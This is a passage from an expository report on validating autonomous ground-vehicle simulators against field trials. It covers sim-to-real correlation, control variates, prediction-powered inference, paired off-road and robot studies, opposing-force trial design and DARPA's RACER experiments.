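A bad simulator can also pass such a check when failures are rare. Suppose a vehicle rolls over in one field mission in 200. Forty field runs have an 82% chance of no rollovers, and a simulator that cannot produce a rollover would then appear to match the field. Zhao and colleagues therefore want testers to consider the quality of the simulator's physical models as well as the statistics.

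### The sim-versus-real correlation coefficient

Kadian and colleagues were interested in a different question: if one robot beats another in simulation, will it also do so in reality? They proposed the sim-versus-real correlation coefficient, which is the ordinary Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores. If system *i* scores *s*ᵢ in simulation and *f*ᵢ in the field, and *s̄* and *f̄* are the averages over all systems, then

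*r* = Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*) / √(Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)² × Σ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)²)

A value near 1 means that systems with higher simulated scores also tend to have higher real ones, and a value near 0 means that simulated scores are almost useless for predicting real ones.

One study tested nine navigation programs in three room layouts, with five routes per layout and three repeats of each, both in simulation and on a real robot. This made 810 runs in total, and the real ones took about 40 hours. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Almost every program succeeded nearly every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. One cause was that the simulated robot slid along a wall after hitting it, while the real robot stopped on contact. The programs had learned to use the sliding to take shorter paths.

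The researchers then tried 22 combinations of simulator settings, with sliding on or off and different amounts of noise in the robot's movements. Turning off both sliding and noise raised the correlation to 0.844. However, they used the same nine programs to choose the settings and calculate the final correlation, so optimisation bias may have inflated the figure. The best match also had no movement noise, which is suspicious because real robots do not move perfectly. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their noise model was unrealistic.

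Simulated scores can correlate strongly with field scores and still be off by a large constant amount, because adding the same amount to every score leaves *r* unchanged. Suppose four versions of the invented scout's software succeed in 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of simulated missions, but only 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of field missions. The correlation is 1, so the simulator ranks the versions correctly, but it overestimates every success rate by 30 percentage points.

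Part of the Kadian group's results followed a similar pattern. On a score from 0 to 1 that combines success with path length, the tuned simulator's scores had a correlation of 0.875 with the real ones. But for the three programs that estimated distances from ordinary camera images, the simulated scores were too low by 0.16, 0.08 and 0.14. One of the three had the second-best real score of all nine programs but only tied for fourth in simulation. Testers should therefore report the average error with the correlation, separately for each type of sensor.

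*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out that correlation is also unstable when all the systems have similar real success rates, and that it does not directly measure whether the simulator ranks them correctly. The paper discusses two alternatives. Rank correlation compares only the order of the systems. Mean maximum rank violation penalizes a reversal more when the two systems are further apart in reality. In the Kadian study, the tuned simulator still reversed five of the 36 pairs, down from nine before tuning.

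Testers also need to know what a published correlation compares. The one in *Sim2Real Predictivity* compares programs, each averaged over many runs. A simulator could rank nine vehicles perfectly and still not help predict which missions any one of them will fail. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, makes this distinction about an evaluation tool whose reported correlations cover only four robot policies. *X2Real* (2026) compares success rates across tasks and reports a correlation of 0.96 for general manipulation tasks, but 0.74 for all tasks. In one task, putting a spoon into a bowl, the robot succeeded in 100% of real attempts and 80% of simulated ones, but it did the task differently in simulation than in reality. Noorani and colleagues call attempts to quantify the sim-to-real gap, including this coefficient, "still mostly notional".

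### Control variates

If a vehicle's simulated and field results are correlated across scenarios, testers can use the simulated results to estimate its field failure rate more precisely from the same number of field runs. Suppose the invented vehicle's testers had drawn their 40 scenarios at random from all 1,000. By chance, the vehicle failed 16 of the 40 (40%) in simulation, compared with 31% of the full set, so the sample is probably harder than average. If the vehicle then fails 17 of the 40 field runs (42.5%), the testers have good reason to adjust this figure downwards when estimating the failure rate for the full set.

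Statisticians call the simulated result a control variate. The adjusted estimate is

*F* = *f̄* + *b*(*s̄*(all) − *s̄*(sample))

where *f̄* is the failure rate in the field runs, *s̄*(all) is the simulated failure rate in the full set and *s̄*(sample) is the simulated failure rate in the scenarios that went to the field. The number *b* is how much more often the vehicle fails in the field after a simulated failure than after a simulated pass. Here it is 0.75 − 0.20, or 0.55. The adjustment is 0.55 × (0.31 − 0.40), or about −5 points, which gives an estimate of 37.5%.

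Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, give the variance of this kind of estimate, when *b* has its best value, as a multiple of the variance without simulation:

1 − *r*² × *k* / (*k* + *n*)

where *n* is the number of paired runs and *k* the number of scenarios run only in simulation. As *k* grows, the multiple approaches 1 − *r*². If a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0, the invented vehicle's simulated and field results have a correlation of about 0.53. With 40 paired runs and 960 others, the multiple is about 0.73, so the 40 field runs are worth about 55 without simulation (40 / 0.73). A correlation of 0.9 and unlimited simulation would make them worth about 210. At 0.2, they would be worth only 42.

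The original design, with 20 scenarios that failed in simulation and 20 that passed, already uses the simulated results, so its testers cannot add this gain to it. Their 40 runs are worth about 50 randomly drawn ones. Splitting the runs in proportion to the full set, with about 12 failed and 28 passed, would make them worth 55, the same as with the control variate. The even split measures precision better because it tests more of the simulated failures in the field.

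Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found the same overlap when using automatic scores to help decide which language-model answers people should grade. After they divided the answers into ten groups by score and sampled each group in proportion to its size, the best correction of the type they tested reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. The simplest sound plan for a vehicle test is therefore to group the scenarios by simulated result, sample the groups in proportion to their size and weight the field results.

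### Prediction-powered inference for robots and cars

Prediction-powered inference, a closely related method, combines many easily obtained predictions with a few reliable measurements. In its basic form, testers start with the simulated failure rate and add the average difference between field and simulated results in the paired runs, which is the same as setting *b* to 1. For the invented vehicle, that correction would be too large, and 40 random field runs would give only about as much precision as 44 runs without the simulator. If the correlation were below about 0.48 and the failure rates stayed the same, the basic method would be worse than ignoring the simulator. Later versions estimate the size of the correction from the data.

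Badithela and colleagues applied the basic form to a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. They tested two control programs, using 60 paired trials for each, and ran up to 700 further simulations for the first and over 2,100 for the second. For the first program, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, and the method saved over 25% of the real trials. For the second, the correlation was 0.59, and the method saved over 20%. When they limited the second program to easier starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the method saved no real trials, because the simulation could not predict the small remaining differences in real performance.

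These savings are smaller than 1 − *r*² would suggest, probably in part because the researchers used confidence intervals that remain valid even for small samples. They warn that the control-variate intervals in *Sim2Val* lack this guarantee and can be too narrow when there are few paired runs, as is usual in a military field trial.

Luo and colleagues report a much larger gain for self-driving cars. They had 138 recorded drives through intersections, a simulated copy of each, and 781 further simulations. The distance to the nearest vehicle in the copies correlated at 0.995 with the distance in the real drives, so adding the simulations made the estimate as precise as one from 807 real drives. But the simulator rebuilt each scene from its recording, which fixed the positions of the other cars, and the distance to the nearest vehicle probably depends heavily on those positions. A scout's success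 or failure over 12 kilometres of rough ground is much harder to reproduce in simulation.

Luo and colleagues tested a four-legged robot and found a correlation of only 0.07 between simulated and real errors in following speed commands. Adding simulation reduced the variance of their estimate by 0.3%. They then used 40 of the 200 paired runs to train a model that predicts the real error from the simulated one and the command, which reduced the variance by 6%. They equate this gain with 38% more real tests, but that figure leaves out the runs used for training, and a 6% lower variance is normally equivalent to only about 6% more tests.

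More recent work changes how testers choose or reuse real runs. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), on robot manipulation, selects its paired trials at random and builds the simulated copies from real scenes. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) actively chooses up to 100 real trials, varying factors such as camera viewpoint and table height. Active selection can reduce the number of trials needed, but testers can't treat the results as a random sample.

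### New tactics, new ground and new software

The 37% estimate applies to one mix of enemy tactics. The observers watched the track in half of the invented vehicle's simulated runs, and the vehicle failed 52% of those. If a real enemy always watched the track, and precision and the false-pass share stayed the same, the field failure rate would be 0.52 × 0.75 + 0.48 × 0.20, or 49%. The testers can check whether those two rates stay the same by doing separate paired runs for each tactic. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) shows that dividing the data into groups helps most when the predictions are more biased or noisier in some groups than in others. This works only for tactics included in the 1,000 scenarios, because reweighting the existing runs cannot account for failures under a tactic that nobody tried.

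New terrain causes the same difficulty, because the simulator's errors on peat may differ from its errors on clay. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) extend *Sim2Val* to data without matching pairs, such as test results from other regions. When they estimated the average error of a car's planned path in Germany, using earlier results from the United States reduced the variance of the estimate by 15% to 20%, but they still needed German results to correct it. An army would likewise need field runs on ground like the enemy's, which may be the hardest data to get.

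*X4Val* can also reuse results from older software, though it still needs some from the newest version. One experiment used a detailed simulation in place of the real world. With 1,000 test results from each of five earlier versions of a driving program and 200 from the newest, the method reduced the variance of its performance estimate for the newest version by 38.4%.

Old paired runs alone are a poor guide to updated software, because engineers repair the failures they can see. Suppose the invented vehicle's engineers fix everything that fails in simulation, the repairs also work in the field, and nothing else changes. The simulated failure rate falls from 31% to zero, but the 138 false passes remain, so the vehicle still fails about 14% of its field missions.

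## What paired simulation and field studies have found

Fixing the failures found in simulation doesn't address false passes, so testers need to know how common false passes are with real vehicles, but there is little published evidence. Of the 235 road-vehicle studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed, only eight reported pass/fail results or how often a person had to take over, while 107 compared sensor data or perception and 96 compared how vehicles moved. About 80% of the surveyed studies released no data or code, so outsiders usually can't count the false passes themselves. There is even less evidence for off-road vehicles, and one of the most thorough comparisons has only 254 real runs.

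### Steering round a box in Mississippi

*Comparing Real and Simulated Performance for an Off-Road Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (Carruth, Goodin and colleagues, 2024) compares real runs of a Polaris MRZR-D4, a light off-road vehicle, with runs in the MAVS simulator. The work comes from Mississippi State University and the US Army's vehicle research centre. A longer technical report by Carruth and colleagues gives the detailed counts.

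The vehicle had to drive down a straight lane, steer round a cardboard box 45 centimetres wide, avoid the fences on either side and return to the centre line. It detected the box with a lidar on its front bar and found its position by satellite. On a gravel road, the team made 50 real runs at each of four speeds, from 5 to 11 metres per second, and recreated them in MAVS. The real vehicle failed in 12 of the 200 runs, and the simulated one in none.

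Carruth and colleagues conclude that the failure rates of the real and simulated vehicles matched within 90% confidence intervals. This holds at three speeds considered separately, but they also report that the rates differed at 11 metres per second, where the real vehicle failed in five of 50 runs. The mismatch is much clearer when the speeds are pooled, because all 12 failures happened to the real vehicle. If both vehicles had the same failure rate and made 200 runs each, the chance of that would be about one in 5,000.

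Most of the failures apparently had little to do with the box. The vehicle worked out its heading from two satellite receivers at opposite corners. Sometimes the receivers started up badly and gave a wrong heading, and the vehicle drove towards the roadside ditch until the operator stopped it. The technical report lists ten of the 12 failures: five departures from the road, four collisions with the box and one case in which the vehicle stopped and did not continue. MAVS did not reproduce the start-up fault, so more simulated runs would not have revealed it. Carruth and colleagues suggest adding such faults to the simulator, but testers would still need field data to know how often they occur.

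The paths and speeds matched better, though partly because the team had tuned the simulator. At 5 metres per second, the real and simulated vehicles each passed the box on the left in 48 of 50 runs. But the researchers thought a slight misalignment of the receivers had caused this preference, and they had built that misalignment into MAVS. They had also fitted the throttle formula to the field results before comparing speeds, so neither match is independent evidence of the simulator's accuracy.

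At every speed, the real vehicle swung wider around the box than the simulated one. In two simulated runs at 9 metres per second, the vehicle over-steered, which the real vehicle never did. This is probably because the simulated steering could move faster than the real steering.

In the earlier, simulation-only part of the project, the team compared three planners in 32,400 runs. At low speeds, two of them often crashed because the box stood in the middle of the lane and they chose a side too late. Late choices might cause fewer crashes in the field, because the real vehicle's slight heading error nearly always determined which side it took at 5 metres per second. However, the team did not compare the planners on the real vehicle.

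### Ruts, mud and a drying field

For soft soil, the team used a rice field recently ploughed to a depth of 30 centimetres. They planned 200 runs but completed only 50 at 5 metres per second and four at higher speeds before summer weather dried the ground. Neither the real nor the simulated vehicle failed, but the real one was slower, although it used more throttle than on gravel. When the team set its target speed to 11 metres per second, it alternated between hard acceleration and complete stops.

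Carruth and colleagues think the main reason was that MAVS did not model ruts, which the real wheels cut 8 to 15 centimetres deep. Up to 45 kilograms of mud also stuck to the vehicle, and the simulator's soil equations describe undisturbed ground, not a ploughed field. Baxter and colleagues used a tyre model tuned to one dry, fine-grained soil, so their rollover results may not hold on wet or ploughed ground.

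The ruts also made the vehicle easier to steer, because they guided its wheels along almost the same line each time and were hard to climb out of. The real and simulated paths agreed fairly well here, but the ruts limited how much the real path could vary. The 50 runs were also not independent, because each run shaped the ground for the next.

An error in simulated speed can change the result of a mission with a time limit. Suppose the invented scouting vehicle averages 3 metres per second in a simulator without ruts, but only 2 on the real ground. Its 12-kilometre trip takes 67 minutes in simulation and 100 in the field, so it meets the 90-minute limit only in the simulator.

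In simulation, increasing rain caused far more failures with a stereo camera than with lidar, but the team could not confirm this in the field.

Related work at the university has continued. Johnson's *Assessment of simulated and real-world autonomy performance with small-scale unmanned ground vehicles* used the same simulator and driving software to compare a simulated and a physical Jackal, a small wheeled robot. *Simulating Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* (Goodin, Moore and colleagues, 2025) added a model of how a vehicle pushes through vegetation such as bamboo, and used it in simulation to measure how much the plants slow the vehicle.

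### Ranking a planner's settings

*Performance Characterization of a Point-Cloud-Based Path Planner in Off-Road Terrain* (2025), a study partly funded by the US Army, used simulation mainly to rank a planner's settings. The vehicle was a Husky, a four-wheeled robot that steers by driving its left and right wheels at different speeds. Its planner uses a lidar map to look for a path that avoids slopes too steep for the robot.

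The researchers tried 20 combinations of settings on computer-generated terrain, running each one 100 times on each of 15 routes. They then tested a good, a typical and a poor combination on a real slope with rocks, gravel and grass, running each one five times on each of two routes, for 30 runs in all. The table gives the median detour, meaning the distance driven beyond the straight line, and the median time the planner took to find a path.

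| Settings | Detour in simulation | Detour in the field | Planning time in simulation | Planning time in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2.8 m | 17.7 m | 12 s | 0.8 s |
| Typical | 4.2 m | 29.6 m | 45 s | 2.9 s |
| Poor | 15.0 m | 52.0 m | 200 s | 16.0 s |

The settings rank in the same order in every column, but the amounts differ greatly. Detours were three to seven times as long in the field. The planner was more than ten times faster there, which the researchers attributed to a different computer and map size. The runs were not strictly paired, because the real slope was not a copy of any simulated terrain. Detours were also almost unavoidable on the real routes, because the team limited the robot's tilt to about 9 degrees to protect it.

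The ranking is less certain than it appears from the medians. If we compare randomly chosen field runs, one with the good settings and one with the typical settings, the good settings give the shorter detour only about 62% of the time. With ten runs each, that could easily be chance. The typical settings beat the poor ones in 87% of such pairs, which would rarely happen by chance. The field runs therefore confirm that the simulator could identify a bad choice of settings, but not that it could identify the better of two reasonable ones.

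All 30 field runs succeeded, compared with about 98% of simulated runs with the same settings. This agreement is weak evidence, because 30 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%. The researchers had also chosen settings with high simulated success rates to avoid damaging the robot, so they did not test whether settings that often failed in simulation would also often fail in the field.

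### Noise in a small rover's camera

Sohail and colleagues give a full count of passes and failures for a LeoRover, a small wheeled robot that follows a track marked with tape. A neural network steers it using camera images. Their guided search produced 600 perturbations, each made of up to ten small patches of noise added to the image. They chose 60 to test on the real robot, 30 that had driven the simulated robot off the track in the Gazebo simulator and 30 that had not.

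Each perturbation was run once on the real robot, and the result was compared with two simulated runs, giving 120 comparisons. Both the simulated and the real robot failed in 58 of these, and both passed in 31. Only the simulated robot failed in three (false alarms), and only the real robot failed in 28 (false passes). The simulation's failure predictions therefore had a precision of 58/61, or 0.95, and a recall of 58/86, or 0.67.

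The false-pass share is more worrying, because 28 of the 59 simulated passes (47%) corresponded to failures on the real robot. This figure is less certain than it looks because the 120 comparisons came from only 60 real runs, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 30% to 64%. Even at 30%, skipping the real test after a pass in this simulator would be unsafe.

Even without a simulator, a tester who predicted failure every time would have had a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 1, because the real robot failed with 43 of the 60 perturbations. The simulator did provide useful information, since the real robot failed with 95% of the perturbations that caused failures in simulation and 47% of those that didn't. The perturbations came from a search designed to cause failures, so none of these figures estimates how often the robot would fail in ordinary use.

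The simulated and real tracks had different shapes, which makes the false passes hard to interpret. The simulated track was a large oval with long straights, while the real one was U-shaped with tighter turns. Sohail and colleagues used different layouts to see whether the perturbations would work on more than one. They say this difference is why the real robot generally left the track sooner, but suggest that the false passes came from factors such as sensor noise, friction and lighting. The track shape could explain many of the false passes too, because a robot that wobbles harmlessly on a straight may run out of room in a tight bend. The definition of failure also differed, since the simulated robot failed if its centre was too far from the middle of the track, while the real one failed if both front wheels crossed the line and the camera lost sight of it.

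The simulator gave some indication of how serious a failure would be. Among the 27 perturbations that caused failures in both settings, those that caused failure sooner in simulation also tended to cause it sooner on the real robot, with a correlation of 0.62. With so few perturbations, the true correlation could plausibly range from about 0.3 to 0.8.

### Two spins in a car park

Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, tested a much more violent manoeuvre, the J-turn, in which a car reverses, spins through 180 degrees and drives off forwards. A learned controller decides when to switch between phases. Its developers had reported a success rate of about 90% on dry asphalt, in tests that always began from the same starting state.

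The new study ran 1,152 trials in CARLA, a driving simulator, varying the weather, the starting state and the switching points. To pass, the car also had to have stopped spinning and sliding by the end of the trial. Only 16.9% of trials passed. A quarter of the trials began half a second after the simulator placed the car on the road, and all of these failed, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension. A real car does not start by dropping onto the road. Without those trials, the pass rate would be 22.6%.

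The researchers then ran a real Mini Cooper through the turn twice, at a low speed that the simulation had predicted would be safe. The car completed the turn safely both times. The table compares these runs with the average of the simulated trials that passed. Yaw rate is how fast the car rotates, and roll is how far its body leans sideways.

| Measure | First real run | Second real run | Simulated average |
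|---|---|---|---|
| Change of heading | 179.3° | 170.7° | 181.6° |
| Peak yaw rate | 40.0° per second | 127.8° per second | 150.0° per second |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.55 m/s² | 4.88 m/s² | 17.0 m/s² |
| Peak roll | 2.63° | 1.94° | 0.25° |

Chandra Shekar and colleagues also report close agreement in peak sideslip, the angle between where the car points and where it is going, with 87.6 degrees on the real car and about 85 in simulation. But they calculated the real car's sideslip from its change of heading instead of measuring it. They assumed that the car kept travelling in nearly the same direction, and folded the result so that it could never exceed 90 degrees. Any car that turns through about 180 degrees has a peak sideslip close to 90 by this method, so the agreement adds almost nothing to the fact that the car turned round.

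The yaw rates are harder to compare because the two cars reached different speeds. In a set of 98 simulated runs under the controller's original conditions, the car's speed peaked at 12.8 metres per second and its yaw rate at 208 degrees per second. The real car's speed peaked at only 5.6 metres per second. Yaw rate is proportional to speed on a path of the same shape, so the real car's yaw rate should have peaked at about 91 degrees per second. The two measured peaks were 40 and 128 degrees per second, one well below this figure and the other well above it. The researchers conclude that yaw rate transfers once they adjust for speed. But they scaled the real curves to the height of the simulated ones before plotting them together, so the plot cannot confirm this conclusion.

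Speed cannot explain the errors in force and roll. The simulated roads had friction coefficients of at most 0.9, which should limit sideways acceleration to about 8.8 metres per second squared, but the simulated average was nearly twice that. Stronger sideways acceleration should also make the car lean more, yet the simulated car leaned about a tenth as far as the real one. The researchers suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff. Tests that use this simulator to look for rollovers could miss them.

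Two successful runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%. For safety, the team sensibly ran the real car only where the simulation predicted it could succeed, so they could not check whether any of the hundreds of simulated failures were false alarms.

### Earlier tests with cars

Road-vehicle researchers had been repeating simulated tests on real vehicles for several years. For the 2020 track tests in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the researchers wrote their scenarios and safety requirements in a precise form, and software generated the simulated tests from them. They concluded that simulation could identify useful track tests, but not that it could replace them.

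*Mind the Gap!* compared a small-scale car with its digital copy in 2021. The tests included abnormal images and images deliberately altered to mislead the driving software. The researchers found important differences even though the copy was faithful, and warned that these threaten testing that uses only simulated cars. They also identified some tests whose results carried over to the physical car, so testers could skip the physical run for those.

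Some later work, such as digital siblings and MultiSim, compared simulators with each other and added no field results. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) included a few runs with a physical vehicle alongside more than 10,000 simulated scenarios. Perception got worse in difficult conditions in the real runs, as it did in simulation. However, the researchers also used the real data to calibrate their simulated environment, so the real runs were not an independent check on the simulations.

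Lambertenghi and colleagues call for public collections of paired runs that include the full table of passes and failures. They also want researchers to separate routine scenarios from those the vehicle only narrowly passes or fails. Without this separation, hundreds of easy passes could make a simulator look accurate even if it got every difficult scenario wrong.

### What carries over and what does not

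The table compares the studies that reported how many real runs they made.

| Study | Vehicle and simulator | Real runs | What agreed | What did not | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carruth and colleagues, gravel | MRZR-D4, MAVS | 200 | Shape of the path; speed | 12 real failures, none simulated | Simulator tuned to the field results |
| Carruth and colleagues, soft soil | MRZR-D4, MAVS | 54 | Shape of the path; no failures in either | Simulated speed too high | Only four runs above 5 m/s; repeated use of the same ruts |
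| *Performance Characterization of a Point-Cloud-Based Path Planner in Off-Road Terrain* | Husky robot, computer-generated terrain | 30 | Order of three groups of settings | Length of detours; planning time | Different terrain; no field failures |
| Sohail and colleagues | LeoRover, Gazebo | 60 | 95% of simulated failures | 47% of simulated passes | Different tracks; one real run per perturbation |
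| Chandra Shekar and colleagues | Mini Cooper, CARLA | 2 | Change of heading | Sideways acceleration; roll | Only conditions predicted to be safe |

Simulated failures have so far been more trustworthy than simulated passes, although only the LeoRover study tested both in any number. In that study and on the gravel road, false passes far outnumbered false alarms. Several other errors were also optimistic. Simulated vehicles drove too fast on soft soil, took shorter detours than the real ones and leaned too little. One likely reason is that much of what simulators leave out, such as ruts, mud and badly started receivers, makes driving harder. However, the Husky's planner was faster in the field, and the two planners that crashed into the simulated box might have done better on a real road.

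The shape of a path is easy to predict when the task largely determines it. A vehicle that has to pass a box and return to the centre of the lane will follow a similar curve in any reasonable simulator. Comparing paths can reveal gross errors, such as steering that turns the wrong way, but it doesn't show how close the vehicle came to failing. Testers need to compare margins for that, such as the distance to the box or the sideways force on the tyres, and these matched less well.

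Accurate sensor data does not guarantee accurate predictions of failure either. In their simulations, Carruth and colleagues measured errors in the lidar data, the map and the estimated position, and found that none strongly predicted whether the vehicle would fail. The effect of an error depends on when and where it occurs, so a small one can cause a crash and a large one on an empty stretch may have no effect. Most road-vehicle studies compare simulated and real sensor data or motion, so they don't show how often a simulator is wrong about whether a vehicle will fail.

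Position estimates have received particularly little attention. Lambertenghi and colleagues found only seven studies that worked on estimating the vehicle's position, and none that mainly aimed to measure or reduce the sim-to-real gap in localisation. Yet wrong heading estimates seem to have caused most of the failures on the gravel road, and a jammer attacks the same part of the system. A simulator that always starts the invented scouting vehicle with a perfect heading will underestimate its failures even before the jamming begins.

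An engineer interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* said that neural networks may behave differently after developers convert and compress them for the vehicle's smaller computer. Paired runs should therefore use the converted version in simulation too, or testers may blame the simulator for a change in the software.

### No paired runs against an enemy that reacts

None of these studies tested a ground vehicle both in simulation and in the field against an opponent that reacts and tries to defeat it. The box in the Mississippi study did not move. The LeoRover's noise patches came from a search for weaknesses, but they were set before each run and did not change during it. In the Delaware model city, random delays replaced the learned opponent on the physical track.

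The closest case is Steiner and colleagues' one-tenth-scale racing car, but its opponents were not trying to stop it. Lambertenghi and colleagues' survey includes 50 studies of how realistic simulated traffic is, but ordinary drivers try not to crash, so a good traffic model is little help in predicting an ambush.

Pairing is harder when the opponent reacts, because a small difference between the two runs can change what the opponent does next. Suppose the invented scouting vehicle reaches the halfway point of its route after 25 minutes in simulation, but soft ground delays it until minute 31 in the field. An enemy patrol crosses that point at minute 28. In simulation, it finds nothing and moves on. In the field, it sees the vehicle approaching and waits for it. From then on the two runs are different scenarios, even though the patrol follows the same rules in both.

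Testers could address this by giving a software-controlled opponent the same rules in both settings and comparing success rates over many runs instead of matching individual runs. They could also record the opponent's movements in a field run and replay them in simulation. If the simulated vehicle succeeds where the real one failed, the opponent's choices cannot be the cause, which leaves chance or an error in the simulated vehicle, sensors or terrain. But the replayed opponent does not react to the vehicle, so replay cannot show whether a simulated opponent would have made the same choices as the real one.

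## Field trials against an opposing force

An opposing force can watch a vehicle and change its plan in response, which a recorded opponent cannot do. Armies have long used such forces to train soldiers, so the ranges, umpires and equipment already exist. Several recent trials have tested autonomous ground vehicles in this setting or a similar one. Their organisers have published plenty about what the vehicles did but very little about how often they failed.

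### Setting up a live trial

A live trial needs ground with more than one usable route. With only one, the opposing force knows where to wait, and the trial doesn't test how the vehicle chooses a route. The testers also need a way to stop the vehicle before it hurts somebody, and each way of stopping it affects the result.

If a safety driver sits in the vehicle, as in the Michigan team's hill trials, the opposing force has to keep its distance. A safety operator can follow in a second vehicle instead, but its noise and dust may lead an observer to spot a scout vehicle that would have gone unnoticed alone. A remote stop avoids both problems, but engineers usually design it to halt the vehicle whenever the radio signal is lost. Jamming that frequency would therefore stop the vehicle regardless of what its driving software would have done, so the opposing force has to avoid jamming it, a restriction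 a real enemy would not face.

Testers must also decide what happens after an intervention. In the off-road experiments of *TravSUITE* (2026), the safety operator drove the robot past the obstacle by remote control and then resumed autonomous driving. The researchers counted collisions separately, because better planning can deal with many cases where a robot stops making progress, but not with collisions. Continuing after an intervention suits a study of navigation, since a single obstacle does not end the run. In a trial against an opposing force, however, the operator would be helping the vehicle past a roadblock that was meant to stop it. The first intervention should therefore count as a failed mission, even if the testers let the vehicle continue to collect more data.

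The opposing force simulates its attacks on the vehicle instead of firing live ammunition. In many exercises, weapons emit harmless laser pulses, and sensors on soldiers and vehicles register the hits. Leaves that would not stop a bullet can block a laser. Lasers also cannot simulate mines or artillery shells, so umpires or software decide the effects of those weapons. In a test of resilience, a hit should not always end the run. For example, if an umpire rules that a hit destroyed the front lidar, the testers could switch that lidar off and see how far the vehicle gets.

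The opposing force should have the same written limits as the simulated adversary, or the two results will not be comparable. The players should be free to choose their tactics within those limits, but some tactics are hard to allow on a range. For example, a ditch deep enough to be realistic could wreck the vehicle, and a shallower one may produce different lidar returns.

Recording the vehicle's own data is the easier part. The vehicles in DARPA's RACER programme collect about 4 terabytes of sensor data an hour, according to the trade site Army Technology. Testers also need an accurate record of the vehicle's position. Baxter and colleagues used a satellite and inertial unit that reported it 100 times a second, with a stated accuracy of 3.6 centimetres. A real jammer could disable that unit along with the vehicle's own receiver, so testers may prefer to imitate jamming by withholding satellite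 positions from the driving software.

Testers should also record where the opposing force was, what it saw and why it acted as it did. Without this record, they can't tell whether a scout reached its observation point unseen because it hid well or because the observers were looking the other way.

### Real vehicles and computed opponents

Some of these difficulties disappear if the vehicle is real and the enemy exists only in software. For the invented scouting vehicle, a program could track its position and use a terrain map to check every second whether an imaginary observer would have a clear view of it. The same program could cut off the vehicle's satellite positioning whenever it entered a jammed area. Nobody would be at risk, and testers could use the same opponent in the simulator, making the field and simulator results much easier to compare.

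In this arrangement, the imaginary observer can see through any tree missing from the map, and the vehicle's sensors cannot detect an enemy who is not physically present. Testers can insert the enemy into the sensor data, as the Aberdeen engineers did with their virtual deer, but the result then depends on simulated sensor data again.

DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) describes the last of six experiments in a programme on robot swarms for infantry in cities. At a training site at Fort Campbell, Tennessee, two contractors fielded more than 300 platforms between them, including small aircraft and backpack-sized rovers. Virtual robots supported the mission alongside the physical ones rather than opposing it. The experiment showed that a commander could direct a partly virtual force on real ground, but it did not test how well the robots withstood an enemy.

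*Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026) describes a much larger exercise, held at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026, that linked live troops, people in simulators and computer-generated forces on both sides. The live opposing force was the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, which plays the enemy for units that train there. More than 100 assessors recorded the results. But the exercise tested a command network, and the simulated units mainly produced messages to load it with realistic traffic, so a vehicle's lidar could not have detected them.

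### RACER's eight experiments

RACER is the most extensive public series of field tests of off-road driving software. From 2022 to 2025, DARPA ran eight experiments with research teams, mostly on military training grounds. It supplied vehicles with the same sensors and computers, so differences in results came mainly from the software. The table gives the published figures, converted from miles.

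| Experiment | Time and place | Autonomous runs | Length of a run | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March–April 2022, Fort Irwin | Over 40 | About 3 km | Just under 32 km/h |
| 2 | September 2022, Camp Roberts, California | None found | None found | None found |
| 3 | March 2023, Fort Irwin | Over 55 | 6–18 km | About 40 km/h |
| 4 | Late 2023, Texas | Over 30 | 5–16 km | 48 km/h |
| 5 | 2024, Fort Cavazos, Texas | None found | None found | None found |
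| 6 and 7 | Between experiments 5 and 8 | None found | None found | None found |
| 8 | Fort Irwin | None found | None found | None found |

In the first experiment, the vehicles struggled most to identify and avoid obstacles at speed, according to DARPA's *RACER’s Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles Teams Expand to a Second Course Location* (2022). The second added larger, steeper hills and slippery ground. In the third, the vehicles drove with nobody aboard for the first time, while a safety operator followed in a chase vehicle. DARPA's *RACER’s off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (2023) reports that a fleet of 12 covered 396 kilometres in 24.6 hours on the course.

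That is an average of 16 kilometres per hour, including any stops that DARPA counted as time on the course. RACER's manager, Stuart Young, wanted the vehicles to keep up with an M1 Abrams tank, which he estimated averages about 28 kilometres per hour off-road, according to AFCEA's *DARPA Envisions Commercial Uses for Autonomous Off-Road Vehicles*. The vehicles averaged little more than half that speed, although their top speed was well above it.

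The fourth experiment was the best test of whether the software could handle unfamiliar terrain. According to DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024), the two remaining teams had never worked in the Texas training areas or seen sensor data from them, and they got no practice before the official runs. The vehicles crossed creeks and dense vegetation and covered over 240 kilometres with nobody aboard. DARPA also reports equivalent performance at night, but gives no separate figures. A new 12-ton tracked vehicle drove another 48 kilometres in a simpler route-following mode.

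After that, few figures were published. JPL (2024), the NASA laboratory that led one of the teams, reported new speed and distance records from the fifth experiment but did not give the figures. *RACER’s finish line* (2026), DARPA's account of the end of the programme, gives no run counts, distances or speeds for the eighth experiment, but it reports that engineers can now retrain the software for new surroundings in a day instead of weeks.

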